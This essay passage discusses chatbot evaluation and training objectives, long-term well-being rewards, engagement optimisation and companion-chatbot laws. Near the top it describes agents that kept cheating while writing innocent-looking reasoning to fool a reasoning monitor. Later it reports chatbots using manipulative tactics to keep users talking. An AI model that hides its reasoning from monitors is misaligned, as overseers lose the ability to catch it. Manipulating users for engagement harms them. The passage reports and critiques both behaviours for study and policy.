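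A later check can reveal faults that nobody could see at first. Jarmak built one that compares an evaluator's scores with whether merged changes survive for 30 days. If the correlation falls too low, the system stops publishing the scores. But it has never run on live data, and survival can't be measured for changes that the project rejected. There is also little evidence for separating signals in general. The main published support that Jarmak cites is a 2022 study of software testing, in which automatic and hand-written guidance together exposed failures that neither exposed alone.

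Companies can undo the separation without meaning to by letting an agent retry until it passes a check. If a faulty check passes a bad change 10% of the time and an agent gets five tries, the bad change gets through with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Training an agent against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can also undo the separation. Jarmak describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which such a monitor caught far more cheating than checks on actions alone. When the researchers trained agents hard against the monitor, the agents kept cheating but wrote innocent-looking reasoning. Jarmak therefore recommends using the monitor's verdict to alert people and keeping it out of the reward.

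### Measuring what happens weeks later

Much of the benefit or harm of personal advice comes after the conversation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode that they train and evaluate on long-term outcomes. They suggest asking willing users days or weeks later whether they regret a decision, see their situation more clearly or have made progress towards a goal.

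One example is a user who keeps asking a chatbot about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but if the chatbot repeats it for weeks, it can keep the user from accepting that the other person probably isn't interested. Rating each answer separately would not reveal this problem.

Training on later outcomes is difficult because one survey answer may have to account for hundreds of messages. Anderson and colleagues suggest a second model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The company can then reward each change in the prediction. If the predictions run 3, 5 and 4, and the prediction counts as zero once the conversation ends, the changes are +2, −1 and −4, which add up to −3. Any conversation that starts at 3 gives the same total, so the extra rewards can speed up learning without changing which conversation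 scores best overall. The real outcome still has to supply the final reward, because a company that trained on the predictions alone would be back to optimising a reward model.

Retention is much easier to measure, and it captures some delayed effects. People tend to abandon a product that repeatedly disappoints them, and in the Netflix data, viewing correlated with continued subscriptions. A company could combine retention with a monthly satisfaction survey to identify users who return out of habit but no longer enjoy the product.

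Dependence can raise both retention and satisfaction scores. Suppose two people ask a chatbot for help with insomnia. One sleeps well after two weeks and stops using it. The other still can't sleep three months later, talks to it every night, and gives it five stars for its company. A 90-day retention metric counts the first user as a loss and the second as a success, and a survey of current users reaches only the second. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, liking and wanting often rose together, yet warmer chatbots brought no detectable gain in health. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better.

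A better check would follow up people who have left as well as those who stayed, and ask about something outside the product, such as sleep. That requires more personal data, and the answers will be noisy because much else happens in a person's life over a month. Someone must also decide what counts as a good outcome. To address the charge of paternalism, Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and letting them overrule it. But users who most want reassurance may never choose to be challenged, and Anderson and colleagues have not tested a model trained this way.

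### Taking engagement out of the objective

For companion chatbots, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues go further in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 workshop paper. They propose that makers of relational chatbots should never optimise for engagement or attachment, and suggest that policymakers could enforce this. They argue that if companies maximise time spent and return visits, training will reward clinginess, false intimacy and arguments that draw the user back in. They would still allow a therapy chatbot to build rapport if the attachment serves a specific goal of the user's.

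Their evidence comes from interviews, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with characters on Character.AI. In one chat, the user mentioned a nine o'clock curfew and the chatbot replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. Such examples show that the behaviour exists, but not that engagement training caused it. Nobody has compared the same companion trained with and without an engagement reward. The well-being app Flourish never used a manipulative farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, which shows that a company can offer a companion without the behaviour.

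A ban might also push a company to stop training on message counts and instead select versions by subscription revenue, which tends to grow with use. To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to inspect training rewards and the criteria for A/B tests, which companies rarely publish.

Laws on companion chatbots have mostly dealt with what the chatbot does, especially to minors. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report that twelve American states had passed such laws by September 2026, and that those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. The common themes they list are disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, protection of minors, responses to crises, and a ban on posing as a licensed professional. They do not list a general ban on optimising for engagement.

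China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the rules. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and curb addictive use. The requirement to curb addictive use addresses the harm itself, whereas Hiniker and colleagues want to remove one of its suspected causes.

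Several American laws taking effect in 2027 address engagement more directly, though only to protect minors. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires operators that know a user is a minor, or that aim their chatbot at minors, to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. Examples include excessive praise and prompting a minor to return for companionship, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026). Oregon bars chatbots from simulating emotional distress when a minor wants to end the conversation, according to another firm, Morgan Lewis (2026).

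The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) says the bill's terms are too vague and calls for testable requirements tied to concrete features. Oregon's rule comes closer to that standard, since an inspector can test it by saying goodbye to a chatbot and reading the reply. But the rule is narrow, which makes it easier to get around. It would cover a chatbot that begs a minor to stay, but apparently not one that promises to reveal "one more thing", the tactic that kept people in the conversation longest in the farewell experiment.

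New York's second chatbot law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 from 1 January, as Levy (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. It also protects anyone whose age the company has not checked, and its definition covers more than products sold as companions, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The banned features include flattery and simulated emotional relationships. Popular AI (2026) points out in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that companies must either remove these features or confirm that a user is an adult, so adults may have to prove their age to keep a companion they like.

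Many people would object to any wider ban because adults are entitled to choose what they enjoy, even if it does nothing for their health. Some evidence supports this objection, since warm chatbots did no measurable harm to the average participant in Kirk and colleagues' trial. If engagement partly reflects enjoyment, a ban would also take some of that enjoyment away. But many people in the farewell experiment kept talking while repeating that they wanted to leave, so it is hard to say they freely chose to stay.

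Hiniker and colleagues' proposal would stop companies from training companions to hold users' attention, but adults could still use companions. Users cannot see this training, so they cannot knowingly accept it. Anderson and colleagues suggest a milder measure that would require companies to disclose whether they optimise each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Users would then decide for themselves.
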